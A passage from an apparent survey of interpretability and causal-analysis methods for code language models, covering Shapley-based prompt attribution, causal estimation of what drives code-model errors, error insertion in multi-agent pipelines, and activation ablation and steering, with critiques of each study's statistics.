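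Frequency also did not match strength in the second experiment, in which BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters, wrote tests for 1,000 Java methods. The method being tested had an average influence of 0.5, and its signature had 0.22. The fields of the surrounding class had an influence of only 0.006, although they accounted for the most tokens in the rationales, about 11,000. A chart of counts alone would have made the fields look most influential.

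When prompts contained only a docstring and no code, the strongest link, at 0.49, was from assertions to exceptions. Those assertions must have come from the model's own output. CodeQ's developers conclude that the model used the first code it wrote as context for the rest. The docstring presumably led to the assertions, but a rationale for a later token doesn't show that earlier influence.

### What carries over to larger models

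These results are mainly of historical interest because codeparrot-small and BART-large are tiny compared with current models. CodeQ's developers chose them to demonstrate the method, which needs access to the weights and a lot of computation. They argue that the method would work on any transformer that predicts one token at a time. This seems right in principle, but a larger model might not rely on the same categories.

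Shi and colleagues found signs that word scores from a small model might not match those from a much larger one. They compared scores from models with 3, 7 and 22 billion parameters, all fine-tuned with QLoRA. The average similarity was 0.36 between the 3B and 7B models but only 0.16 between the 3B and 22B models. For example, one regulation requires at least 2.2 metres of headroom in sheltered car parks. All three models gave weight to "headroom", but only the largest gave strong weight to "2.2 metres", the value a script needs to check the rule.

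This comparison covers only 15 regulations, and the smallest model was a Llama and the other two were from Mistral, so the difference may not be due to size alone. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a current model depends on indentation because codeparrot-small did. Outsiders can't use CodeQ's method to test whether a model depends on indentation if its owner offers it only over the internet, because they can't fine-tune it in the required way.

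### Sharing the credit between a docstring and a signature

Parts of a prompt often work together. Suppose a model writes a particular correct completion with these probabilities, depending on whether the prompt contains a docstring D and a signature S:

| Prompt contains | Probability of the completion |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| D only | 0.3 |
| S only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The docstring raises the probability by 0.2 on its own but by 0.4 if the signature is already there. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, takes the average over every order in which the parts could arrive:

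| Order | Gain from D | Gain from S |
|---|---|---|
| D, then S | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| S, then D | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |

D scores 0.3 and S scores 0.5. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For n parts, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

where the sum covers every set A of parts that doesn't include part i, and v(A) is the outcome when the prompt contains only the parts in A. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the parts in A arrive before part i.

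The two scores don't show whether the parts depend on each other. The interaction between D and S is the difference between what D adds with S and what it adds without S, which here is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Very different prompts can have the same Shapley values:

| Relationship | Neither | D only | S only | Both | Score of D | Score of S | Interaction | Loss if D is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
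| Each helps the other | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Overlapping | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

Deleting the docstring would cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 in the first row but wouldn't lower it in the last. A developer who sees only the score of 0.3 can't tell which will happen. With two parts, the simplest solution is to show all four probabilities. With more parts, a tool could report the interaction for each pair, though ten parts make 45 pairs.

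Calculating Shapley values exactly for n parts requires a result for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, so most tools estimate the values from a sample. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for models that return only text. It removes parts of a prompt, has the model respond again, and measures how similar the new response's words are to the original's. A part's score is the average similarity for the prompts that include it minus the average for those that don't. The method always tests the prompts that lack exactly one part, and a sampling ratio determines how many other combinations to add.

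TokenSHAP takes a plain average over all subsets, which gives a measure related to the Shapley value, called the Banzhaf value. The two are the same for two parts but can differ for three or more. If an output appears only when three parts are all present, each part has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 instead of 1. TokenSHAP rescales the scores at the end, which hides the shortfall.

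Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. But randomly assigned scores, which should show no difference, gave a gap of 0.017, so up to half of the apparent success could be due to chance.

### Scoring requirements instead of tokens

A score for every word of a request isn't much help to a developer who wants to know whether the model took account of a particular requirement. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, adapted TokenSHAP to larger units in a tool called FeatureSHAP. It works as follows:

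1. Split the input into meaningful parts. For a written request, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) copies out each requirement word for word. For code, a parser separates the function's header from its top-level statements.
2. Remove one or more parts and run the model on the rest.
3. Measure how similar the new output is to the original. For code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and the flow of data. For text, it uses BERTScore, which compares meaning.
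4. Calculate a score for each part and rescale the scores to add up to 1.

In one example, a model summarized a function that creates a virtual machine and waits for the operation to finish. The header scored 45.5%, and a line that stores the operation's name scored 0%.

FeatureSHAP needs only the model's text output, so it works on closed models. Because the model writes a new output each time, the scores also include indirect effects like that of the comment in `rank`. But a trivial change in the new output, such as a different variable name, can lower the similarity throughout the function and make the removed part look more important than it was.

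Grouping a 200-token prompt into eight parts cuts the number of subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. Vitale and colleagues also set the sampling ratio to 0, so an eight-part prompt takes only eight runs plus one on the original prompt. But they describe calculating exact scores for prompts of up to 12 parts, which would take up to 4,096 runs each, so it isn't clear which procedure produced all of their results.

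At a sampling ratio of 0, the method ranks the parts by the effect of deleting each one separately. It can then miss redundant parts, as deleting single lines from `greet` did, so a requirement that the prompt states twice may score close to zero both times. Horovicz and Goldshmidt's estimates were more accurate than single deletions only at sampling ratios of at least 0.4, or about 100 runs for eight parts.

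Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, none of them close to today's best models. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. A correct method should give the sentence a score near zero. For code generation, FeatureSHAP's average score for the sentence was between 0.010 and 0.029, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for random scores.

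This test is easy to pass. It includes only cases where the model's output is the same with or without the extra sentence, so a method based on deletion is almost certain to give that sentence a low score. Of about 990 code-generation prompts with at most 12 parts, between 127 and 395 met this condition, depending on the model. In most cases, then, an extra sentence about something like zebras changed the code, though probably often just its wording. A good explanation would give the sentence some weight in those cases, but the test doesn't cover them.

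In a harder version, the extra sentence came from another programming task. Vitale and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini guess the scores from the prompt and the output, without removing any part of the prompt. FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant part a lower average score in five of the eight combinations of model and task, and GPT-5-mini did so in the other three. GPT-5-mini could have based its low scores on the sentence being out of place, so they aren't evidence that it identified what had influenced the output.

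Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that related parts, such as a docstring and a signature, can distort the scores, and they leave measuring interactions to future work. The table of three prompts above shows why the distortion matters to a developer who wants to shorten a prompt by removing its low-scoring parts.

### Replacing a token and continuing

FeatureSHAP changes the prompt, while in *TokenScope* the user swaps tokens in the output. In one demonstration, a small Qwen model completes a sorting function, and the user replaces `return` with `print`. The tool displays the original and new continuations as branches of a tree, so the user can compare them and see how that token affected the rest of the code.

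TokenScope computes most of the numbers it displays without changing the prompt or the model. For each token, it shows the probability, the surprisal (−log p), the entropy of the distribution over possible next tokens, and the margin between the two most probable tokens. Suppose a model gives `return` a probability of 0.55. The margin is 0.15 if the second most probable token has a probability of 0.40, which makes the choice close, and 0.50 if that token has a probability of 0.05. These figures measure the model's uncertainty but don't show which part of the prompt caused it.

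Another score, attention mass, measures how much later tokens attend to a given token. It is the sum of the attention weights from all later tokens, divided by N − 1, where N is the length of the sequence. This favors early tokens because more tokens come after them. For example, if every later token in a sequence of 101 gives a weight of 0.02, the first token scores 0.02, but the 91st scores only 0.002 because just ten tokens follow it. Even without this distortion, attention mass would have the weaknesses of attention weights in general.

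TokenScope needs access to the model's probabilities and attention weights, and its grouping of tokens by code structure works only for Python. Recording this data slows generation, though the developers don't say by how much. They demonstrate the tool on examples but don't test whether its scores are accurate or help people find errors.

| Score | Where it comes from | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
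| CodeQ rationale | Adding tokens to an empty context | Intervention on the input of a fine-tuned model |
| CodeQ category count | Adding up rationales | Interventions, but the totals also reflect how common each category is |
| FeatureSHAP score | Removing parts of the prompt and generating again | Intervention on the prompt |
| TokenScope branch | Replacing an output token and continuing | Intervention on the output |
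| TokenScope confidence, margin, entropy and surprisal | The model's probabilities | Observation of uncertainty |
| TokenScope attention mass | Attention weights | Observation of attention |

A token's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to its effect on the code. In `rank`, the comma that led to the descending sort had a probability of 0.90, so a display that highlights uncertain tokens would probably skip it. Replacing the comma with a closing bracket would show that everything after it depended on the comma, and deleting the comment would show why the model generated it. The developer needs both interventions to connect the request for "highest to lowest" with `reverse=True`.

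## Estimating which properties of code cause errors across a dataset

Deleting the comment from `rank` shows how one comment affected the model's prediction for one function. A team may instead want to know whether comments, bugs or long functions generally make a model's predictions worse, and may have only a large collection of code and the model's errors on it. Palacio and colleagues designed do_code for such questions. It estimates the average effect of a property of the code on the model's predictions, after adjusting for confounders. Its four steps are to draw a graph of the assumed causes, identify the quantity to estimate, estimate it and try to refute the result.

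### From a graph to an estimate

The graph is a structural causal model. Its arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and each variable has an equation that sets its value:

xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ, uᵢ)

Here uᵢ stands for everything the graph leaves out. In the study of buggy code, T is whether a method is buggy or fixed, Y is the model's error on it, and Z is a set of confounders. Arrows run from T to Y and from Z to both T and Y. Palacio and colleagues list 16 candidates for Z, including lines of code, loops, string literals and nested blocks. They reason that longer code tends to contain more bugs and may also affect how well the model predicts. These arrows are assumptions based on the researchers' knowledge of software and aren't discovered from the data.

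Identifying the effect means finding a formula that expresses it in terms of the available data. The path T ← Z → Y links T to Y even if T has no effect, and statisticians call it a back-door path. If holding Z constant blocks every such path, and Z contains no consequences of T, the adjustment formula applies:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The ordinary conditional probability differs only in its last term:

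P(Y | T = t) = Σ_z P(Y | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z | T = t)

If Z is length, the ordinary version weights the results for buggy code by the lengths of the buggy functions alone. The adjusted version weights them by the lengths of all the functions. The average treatment effect is the difference between two adjusted averages:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Fixed code is 1 and buggy code is 0 in this study, so a negative ATE on the error would mean that fixing bugs reduces the error.

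To see the formula at work, take the earlier example of function length, but with a model that completes 80% of short functions correctly and 50% of long ones. A team tests it on 200 unrelated functions:

| | Buggy | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Long functions | 80, of which 40 correct | 20, of which 10 correct |
| Short functions | 20, of which 16 correct | 80, of which 64 correct |
| Raw accuracy | 0.56 | 0.74 |
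| Adjusted accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The raw gap is 18 percentage points. Half of the 200 functions are long, so the adjusted accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 for both groups, and the ATE is zero.

With 16 confounders instead of one, few functions match on all of them, so a table like this would be mostly empty. The usual solution is the propensity score, the probability that a function belongs to the fixed group given its values of Z. In the example, it is 0.2 for long functions and 0.8 for short ones. Propensity score matching pairs each fixed function with a buggy one that has a similar score and averages the differences in Y. Palacio and colleagues use matching for yes-or-no properties such as bugs, and linear regression for numerical ones such as the number of layers in a model.

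### Four attempts at refutation

The last step is to change the data or the graph and check whether the estimate responds as it should. The final column shows these tests applied to the estimate of an analyst who forgot to account for length in the example and reported that fixing bugs raises accuracy by 0.18.

| Test | What changes | Expected result | Result for the mistaken 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
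| Random common cause | Z gains a variable made of random numbers | Same estimate | About 0.18 |
| Unobserved common cause | The data gain a simulated confounder related to T and Y | Similar estimate | Depends on the simulated strength |
| Placebo | Random labels replace T | About zero | About zero |
| Data subset | A random part of the data is removed | Same estimate | About 0.18 |

The mistaken estimate passes three of the four tests. Random numbers are unrelated to length, so adding them can't reveal that length is missing. Shuffling the labels or using less data can't reveal it either. Simulating a confounder is more relevant, but it shows only how far the estimate would move if a confounder of a certain strength existed, not whether one exists. These tests can give good reason to distrust an estimate that fails them, but passing mainly shows that the calculation is stable.

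### Seven questions about small models

Palacio and colleagues applied do_code to seven questions. For six, they trained their own models on Java methods: a basic recurrent network (RNN), several gated recurrent networks (GRUs) and several versions of GPT-2. For the seventh, they used CodeBERT. All of these models are tiny by today's standards, so the findings are mainly of historical interest.

| Question | Test data | Result |
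|---|---|---|
| Does fixing bugs change the error? | 64,722 Java methods | ATEs near zero |
| Does removing comments change it? | 6,664 Java methods | ATEs near zero, but the tests failed |
| Do small rewrites change it (names, literals, types, layout, comments)? | 666 Java methods | ATEs of 0.56 to 0.87 |
| Do larger rewrites change it? | 8,097 Java methods | ATEs of −0.27 to 0.11, with no consistent direction |
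| Do more layers change it? | GRU and GPT-2 models | ATEs of −0.006 and −0.012 |
| Do more units per layer change token probabilities? | Mainly GRU models | ATEs near zero |
| Is masking one type of syntax element worse than masking random tokens? | 8,299 Python methods | Random masking did more harm |

The buggy-code question gave the most striking result. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, measures how far apart the errors on buggy and fixed code are:

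| | RNN | GRU | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| ATE on cross-entropy | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| With a random common cause | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| With an unobserved common cause | −0.0003 | 0.00002 | −0.0001 |
| With a placebo | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| On a subset of the data | −0.0003 | −0.00004 | −0.0002 |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that the presence of bugs doesn't appear to influence these models' predictions and that the large distances are due to confounding. They describe the estimates as robust, but the tests are not very informative about an effect this small. GPT-2's placebo result is 0.0001, which is close to zero, as it should be, but is also half the size of the estimate it is supposed to check.

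The estimates for comment removal were not robust. For the RNN, removing comments had an ATE of 0.0023. This fell to 0.0011 when a random variable was added, 0.0002 with a simulated confounder, and 0.0012 on a subset of the data. Palacio and colleagues rightly decline to draw a causal conclusion about comments. They suggest that hidden confounders are responsible, and mention a shortage of data as another possible reason. The failure of the random-variable test points more towards an unstable estimate, because an unrelated variable shouldn't matter. With only a few thousand methods, adding it may have changed which ones the matching paired up. Whatever the cause, these results don't establish whether comments have an effect.

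The figures for this question in the study's text also differ from those in its results table. The text gives a distance of 0.998 for GPT-2's predictions of operators, which means that removing comments shifted them almost completely, but the table gives 0.002, which means hardly any shift. The other distances the text gives for individual token types are also one minus the figures in the table. The text is more likely to be right about operators, because they had by far the largest ATE of any token type in GPT-2's results for comments.

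The standard for passing was also inconsistent. For small rewrites, a simulated confounder cut all three ATEs roughly in half, from 0.63 to 0.30 in the RNN's case, and the study still calls them stable. There was too little data to run the placebo and subset tests. A second method, based on an instrumental variable, gave ATEs between 0.0008 and 0.0018, more than 300 times smaller. An instrumental variable has to affect the outcome only through the treatment, but the one used here, the number of subwords in a method, probably affects the error directly, so the smaller estimates are not reliable. Still, the gap between the two sets of estimates means the study's main positive finding depends heavily on the method of analysis.

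The masking question was a real experiment, because the researchers chose which tokens to hide. For one type of loop clause, the correlation with a similarity score was −0.42, but the ATE was −0.05. The researchers treated gaps like this as evidence of confounding in other cases but report no confounding here, which seems inconsistent.

### A distance is not a difference in means

The argument that bugs have no effect depends on comparing a large distance with a tiny ATE. The standard Jensen-Shannon divergence between distributions P and Q is

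JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an uneven measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distance is the square root of the divergence. Palacio and colleagues define it as the square, but this seems to be a slip in the text only. In one comparison they report a divergence of 0.004 and a distance of 0.06, and √0.004 is about 0.063, whereas 0.004² is 0.000016.

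The bigger problem is that they calculated the distances after bootstrapping. Bootstrapping means drawing many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recording a summary of each. If the summary is the mean, as it usually is, the spread of the results shrinks as the dataset grows. Two sets of bootstrapped means can then be far apart even if the underlying errors overlap almost completely.

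Suppose there are 50,000 buggy and 50,000 fixed methods, and the cross-entropy has a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The standard error of each mean is then about 0.0045. If the two means differ by 0.009, the distance between the original distributions is only about 0.004, but the distance between the distributions of the bootstrapped means is about 0.7, which is close to the figures for the RNN and GPT-2. With more data, this second distance would approach 1 even though bugs would have no more effect.

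To show that confounding inflated the apparent effect of bugs, the study would need to compare the raw difference in means with the adjusted difference, which are both in units of cross-entropy. In the worked example, the raw difference is 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18 and the adjusted difference is 0.65 − 0.65 = 0.

The results for layers raise the same issue. For brackets and other tokens that mark blocks of code, the correlation between the number of layers in GPT-2 and the probability it gave the right token was 0.73, while the ATE was 0.018. Palacio and colleagues take this as evidence of confounding, perhaps by the size of the methods. But an ATE from a linear regression is normally the effect of one extra unit, here one layer. Their GPT-2 models had 6, 12 and 24 layers, so going from 6 to 24 would raise the probability by 18 × 0.018, or about 0.32, which is a large effect.

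The size of a test method can't influence how many layers a model has, so size can't be a confounder if all the models processed the same methods. Chance is a more serious concern, since only three GPT-2 models were trained. One of them may have turned out better for reasons unrelated to its layers, and testing it on thousands of methods wouldn't reveal this.

### Does length cause the bug, or the fix cause the length?

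Palacio and colleagues propose length as the confounder for buggy code, though its correlation with the error was much weaker for the GRU (0.36) than for the RNN and GPT-2. Part of the correlation may come from how they calculated the error. Their formula for cross-entropy adds up the loss over all the tokens in a method, so if they used it as written, a longer method would have a higher total even if each token was just as easy to predict.

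A confounder also has to differ between the groups, and the distance between the lengths of buggy and fixed methods was only 0.06. If this distance and the 0.67 for GPT-2's errors were calculated in the same way, the difference in length is too small to explain the difference in error. If the 0.67 is high only because of bootstrapping, the actual difference in error is not large, and length could explain it.

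Code length can also be a mediator (a step between cause and effect) instead of a confounder. The dataset contains methods before and after a bug fix, and a fix often changes the length by adding or removing code. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure.

The worked example gives the opposite answer if the causal arrow is reversed. Suppose the 100 fixed functions are the same 100 functions after repair, and 60 of the repairs turned a long function into a short one. The repairs then raised accuracy by 18 points, entirely by shortening the code. The adjusted figure of zero is still correct, but it now measures only the effect the repairs had apart from the change in length. The numbers are identical in both cases, so choosing the right interpretation requires knowing how the data arose.

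When each method has a buggy and a fixed version, a simpler approach is to run the model on both, subtract its error on one from its error on the other, and average the differences across methods. This doesn't require propensity scores or a list of confounders, because both versions come from the same method, by the same programmer, in the same project. The average includes any effect of the change in length. To separate out that effect, a researcher could pad the shorter version with neutral text, as Bian and colleagues did with comments when they tested vulnerability detectors.

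### When the alternative is retraining

Palacio and colleagues argue for observational estimates mainly on practical grounds. Training hundreds of models is expensive, and researchers can't make developers strip the comments from a training corpus. They also note that their test sets contain code as programmers actually wrote it, unlike the artificial programs in research on adversarial examples. This is an advantage over methods that delete tokens until the code no longer resembles the training data. Because the graph shows every assumption, other researchers can see which arrow they disagree with.

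The argument is strongest for questions about training. Testing five yes-or-no properties of a training corpus in every combination would take 32 training runs, or 96 if each combination is run three times to average out chance. That may be affordable for a model the size of GPT-2 but not for a current large one. However, an observational study of training data needs many existing models trained on different data, and companies rarely publish enough detail about their data for such a study.

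The argument is weaker for most of the questions in the do_code study, which concern the code that a finished model receives. The study's introduction describes the small rewrites as part of the training data, but the experiment used them only to test the models. Rerunning a small model on a different version of a method takes a fraction of a second. Observational estimates are still useful when rerunning is impossible, such as when a company has withdrawn the model and only records of its past completions remain.

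### Prompts that the researchers wrote themselves

In *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on do_code, extend it to software studies in general. They add steps for exploring the data and checking the graph, and warn that a hidden confounder can bias the result and that a single missing or reversed arrow can substantially change it.

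They demonstrate the method by testing whether the wording of a prompt affects how well GPT-3 completes Python code. They had the model complete about 2,900 functions, using three prompts for each. The control prompt contained the start of the function, the second only its signature, and the third its signature, opening lines and docstring. They measured the edit distance between the output and the original code, so a positive effect means worse code.

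| Method | Signature only, compared with control | Full description, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score matching | 0.004 (p = 0.42) | −0.010 (p = 0.29) |
| Stratification or weighting by propensity score | 0.009 (p = 0.001) | −0.008 (p = 0.001) |
| Instrumental variable | 0.14 (p = 0.001) | 0.14 (p = 0.001) |

The estimated effect of the full description is either slightly helpful or clearly harmful, depending on the method. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the prompts had no statistically significant effect, but only the matching results support this, and they consider stratification and weighting more robust than matching.

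None of these methods was necessary. Every function appeared under every prompt, so properties of the functions can't confound the comparison. The researchers could simply have subtracted one prompt's edit distance from another's for each function. Their experiment observed the same code generator under different treatments, although they justify causal modelling partly by saying that a study can't do this.

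The instrumental-variable results have another flaw. One of the instruments is the number of words in the prompt, which depends on the prompt template that the researchers chose. This makes the word count a consequence of the treatment, so it can't serve as an instrument for it.

*Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (2023), an earlier study of ChatGPT, has a similar problem. It reports an effect of about −5% for one prompt style and 3% for another, after adjusting for variables that include prompt size and the number of output tokens. The prompt style can affect both of these variables, so adjusting for them may have removed part of the effect or introduced a new bias.

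The 2026 study also uses a random variable to check for hidden confounders, but this check can't detect them, as the mistaken 0.18 shows.

### Learning the graph from the data

*Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also studied the wording of prompts, but used an algorithm to work out most of the graph. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase Python programming problems according to 12 instructions, such as "make it shorter" or "you are a senior programmer". GPT-Neo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which have all long since been superseded, then wrote code for about 6,000 versions of the problems.

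For each version, the researchers calculated 255 linguistic features, such as vocabulary variety, and 10 measures of the code, including the share of tests it passed. They used the DiBS algorithm to search for arrows from the instructions to the linguistic features and from those features to the code. The resulting graphs had 45 to 50 variables and 177 to 192 arrows.

The analysis of an instruction works as follows:

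1. Estimate the instruction's ATE on each measure of the code, and select the three measures it affects most.
2. Use the graph to find the linguistic features that lead to each of these measures.
3. Calculate each feature's average value with and without the instruction, and estimate how much that change in the feature would alter the code.
4. Report the features with the largest estimated effects as the explanation.

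The estimates come from double machine learning. One model predicts the treatment from the confounders, and another predicts the outcome from the same confounders. A third measures how well the unexplained part of the treatment predicts the unexplained part of the outcome.

The researchers controlled the instructions, so comparing the code with and without an instruction is a direct experiment. In a pilot study with ChatGPT, longer versions of the problems raised the test pass rate by about 1 percentage point, and shorter versions lowered it by 0.3. These differences are small, but they go against the main analysis's advice to keep prompts short. That advice relies largely on how closely the code resembled a reference solution, and correct code doesn't have to resemble one.

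The effects of the linguistic features are only estimates, because nobody changed the variety of a prompt's vocabulary while keeping everything else the same. A rephrased problem may also be clearer or leave out a condition. For GPT-4, the number of references to money per sentence was one of the features that most often appeared as an explanation. Ji and colleagues consider features of this kind reasonable, since they reflect how much information a prompt contains. But the rephrasing prompt asked the model to keep mathematical symbols in LaTeX, which often puts dollar signs around them, so the feature may have counted formulas instead.

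They checked the graphs by using them to predict the measures of the code. For the pass rate, the predictions accounted for 76% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But good predictions don't show that the graphs' arrows are right. In an example from their paper, a problem's difficulty determines the quality of the prompt, and both determine the quality of the code. A formula based on difficulty alone predicts the code's quality perfectly but wrongly implies that the prompt has no effect.

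Ji and colleagues' final test provides better evidence because it uses real outputs. They used the graphs to choose combinations of instructions and then had the models write code. For GPT-4, similarity to the reference solutions rose from 0.487 to 0.562, compared with 0.532 for the best single instruction. For GPT-Neo, it fell from 0.707 to 0.611. By this measure, the graph helped in choosing prompts for GPT-4, but this doesn't confirm its explanation of why they worked.

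### Breaking one step of a multi-agent system

In some systems, one agent writes the requirements, another designs the program and a third writes the code. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji et al., 2026) tested which of these intermediate outputs the final code depends on by inserting errors into them. It mainly studied MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, and divided its intermediate outputs into 12 features, such as the problem statement, the data structures and the list of required packages.

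CAM starts with a problem that the system has solved correctly and proceeds as follows:

1. Have a language model write a plausible but wrong version of one feature.
2. Substitute it for the original, run the system again and test the final code.
3. If the code fails, record the feature as important. If it passes, record which other features changed.
4. Repeat with combinations of two to five features, skipping any that contain a smaller combination already known to cause failure. Stop after at most 100 runs.

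The score for feature f is

FR(f) = (1/|P|) Σ_p Σ_S (1/|S|)²

where P is the set of problems and the inner sum covers every important combination S that contains f. A feature that breaks the code alone scores 1 for that problem, and one that breaks it only together with one particular other feature scores ¼. A feature that belongs to four such pairs also scores 1, so the score doesn't show whether an error in that feature would be enough by itself.

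The problem statement and the data structures were among the five most important features in all 12 model-dataset pairs. Of the important feature combinations that included the problem statement, 97% consisted of it alone. This is expected, since a system that receives the wrong problem will usually solve that one instead. For the choice of programming language, 79% of the important combinations caused failure only when another feature also contained an error. Tests that change one feature at a time would miss these cases, just as deleting one line at a time missed the redundant causes in `greet`.

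These scores come from rerunning the system, so they don't depend on a list of confounders. They do depend on the errors that the language model wrote, although a manual check found 99 of 100 to be coherent and realistic. Some failures may also occur by chance. Lyu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and report that the rankings were stable over three runs, but agents can still vary at that setting. If an unchanged system failed 2% of the time, 100 runs on one problem would produce about two failures unrelated to the inserted errors. Repeating the original run several times would show how common such failures are.

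CAM also shortens its search in a way that could miss some causes. If an error in one feature changes several later features and the code still passes, CAM skips combinations of those later features. But those features may have changed without becoming wrong, so actual errors in them could still break the code.

The studies differ in how much they measured directly:

| Study | Changed and run again | Estimated with a causal graph |
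|---|---|---|
| Palacio and colleagues | Masked tokens; numbers of layers and units | Effects of bugs, comments and rewrites |
| Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues | Three prompts for the same functions | Effects of those prompts after adjustment |
| Ji and colleagues | Rephrasing instructions; final choice of prompts | Effects of linguistic features |
| Lyu and colleagues | Errors in intermediate outputs; repairs; removal of features | None of the importance scores |

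Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the scores help repair failures. They took 18 failed problems from each of the 12 combinations and rewrote the three highest-scoring features to make them clearer and more complete. This fixed 73.6% of the failures, compared with 27.8% for rewriting three random features and 39.4% for rewriting the three longest. The scores came from problems the system had solved, so the test shows that they carry over to problems it had failed. The three features may not have contained the original mistake, though, because a clearer problem statement could make up for an error elsewhere.

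Removing low-scoring features was less reliable. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on realistic programming tasks, leaving out four of the 12 features cut the length of the intermediate outputs by 34% and raised the success rate by 6% in relative terms. On competition problems, the same step lowered the success rate by 9% to 18%, depending on the model. The scores on these problems were more evenly spread, so even the lowest-ranked features may have contained information that the system needed.

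## Intervening on the model's internal activations

CAM inserted errors into the documents that agents pass to one another. A single model also has intermediate results, called activations, which are long lists of numbers. Anyone with the model's weights can overwrite these numbers during a run and see how the output changes.

### Layers, heads and activations

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another, so the position after `width *` can receive information about `height`. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for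 the next token.

Activations are the numbers a model computes for one particular input, while its weights are the same for every input. CodeLlama-7B, an open code model from 2023, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 1,024 heads. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of smaller units called neurons.

### One pair of prompts, three experiments

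Kumar and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one, which differ in programming language:

```python
# language: python
def add(a, b):
    return a + b
# language: python
```

```rust
// language: rust
fn add(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { a + b }
// language: rust
```

The next token should open a new function, with `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust. They score the model's choice as

Δ = P(tokens typical of Rust) − P(tokens typical of Python)

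so Δ is near 1 if the model is about to write Rust and near −1 if it is about to write Python. Suppose we suspect that one feed-forward block carries the choice. These numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Change to the block's activations | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | None | 0.80 |
| Python | None | −0.70 |
| Rust | Ablation: substitute their average over many prompts | 0.65 |
| Python | Patching: copy them from the Rust run | −0.20 |
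| Python | Steering: add the average Rust-minus-Python difference, multiplied by 4 | 0.40 |

Ablation tests whether the block is necessary. Here Δ falls by only 0.15, so the model can largely do without it. Other parts, such as the second unsafe call in `greet`, may be doing the same job. Some researchers set the activations to zero instead of their average, but the average is closer to what later layers normally receive.

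Patching tests whether the block's activations are sufficient to reproduce the choice in the other run. Inserting them moves Δ a third of the way from −0.70 to 0.80, so the model still doesn't prefer Rust.

Steering makes the model prefer Rust, but using four times the usual difference may produce activations that never occur in an ordinary run, just as deleting tokens can produce code that no one would write. The result therefore shows that the block can control the output under strong steering, but not that it normally does.

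### Neurons that a model needs to write Go

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used ablation to look for neurons that serve a single programming language. They gave each neuron a score for each language:

score = average of |activation| × |gradient of the error|

The gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as the activation changes, so the product roughly estimates how much the neuron matters to the prediction. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its next-highest score and among the highest overall.

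They then set these neurons to zero and had the model solve programming problems, with three attempts at each. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. These are the shares of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved:

| Neurons set to zero | Go | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| 315 Go neurons | 4.3% | 44.5% | 43.9% |
| 315 random neurons | 32.9% | 48.2% | 42.7% |
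| 4,656 Python neurons | 26.8% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| 4,656 random neurons | 31.1% | 37.8% | 37.2% |

The 315 neurons are necessary for Go and make little difference to Python. The "Python" neurons are almost as necessary for JavaScript as for Python, so their name is misleading. The random sets are needed for comparison because removing enough neurons of any kind lowers performance. For example, removing 2,290 random neurons cut the C++ result from 47.6% to 31.1%.

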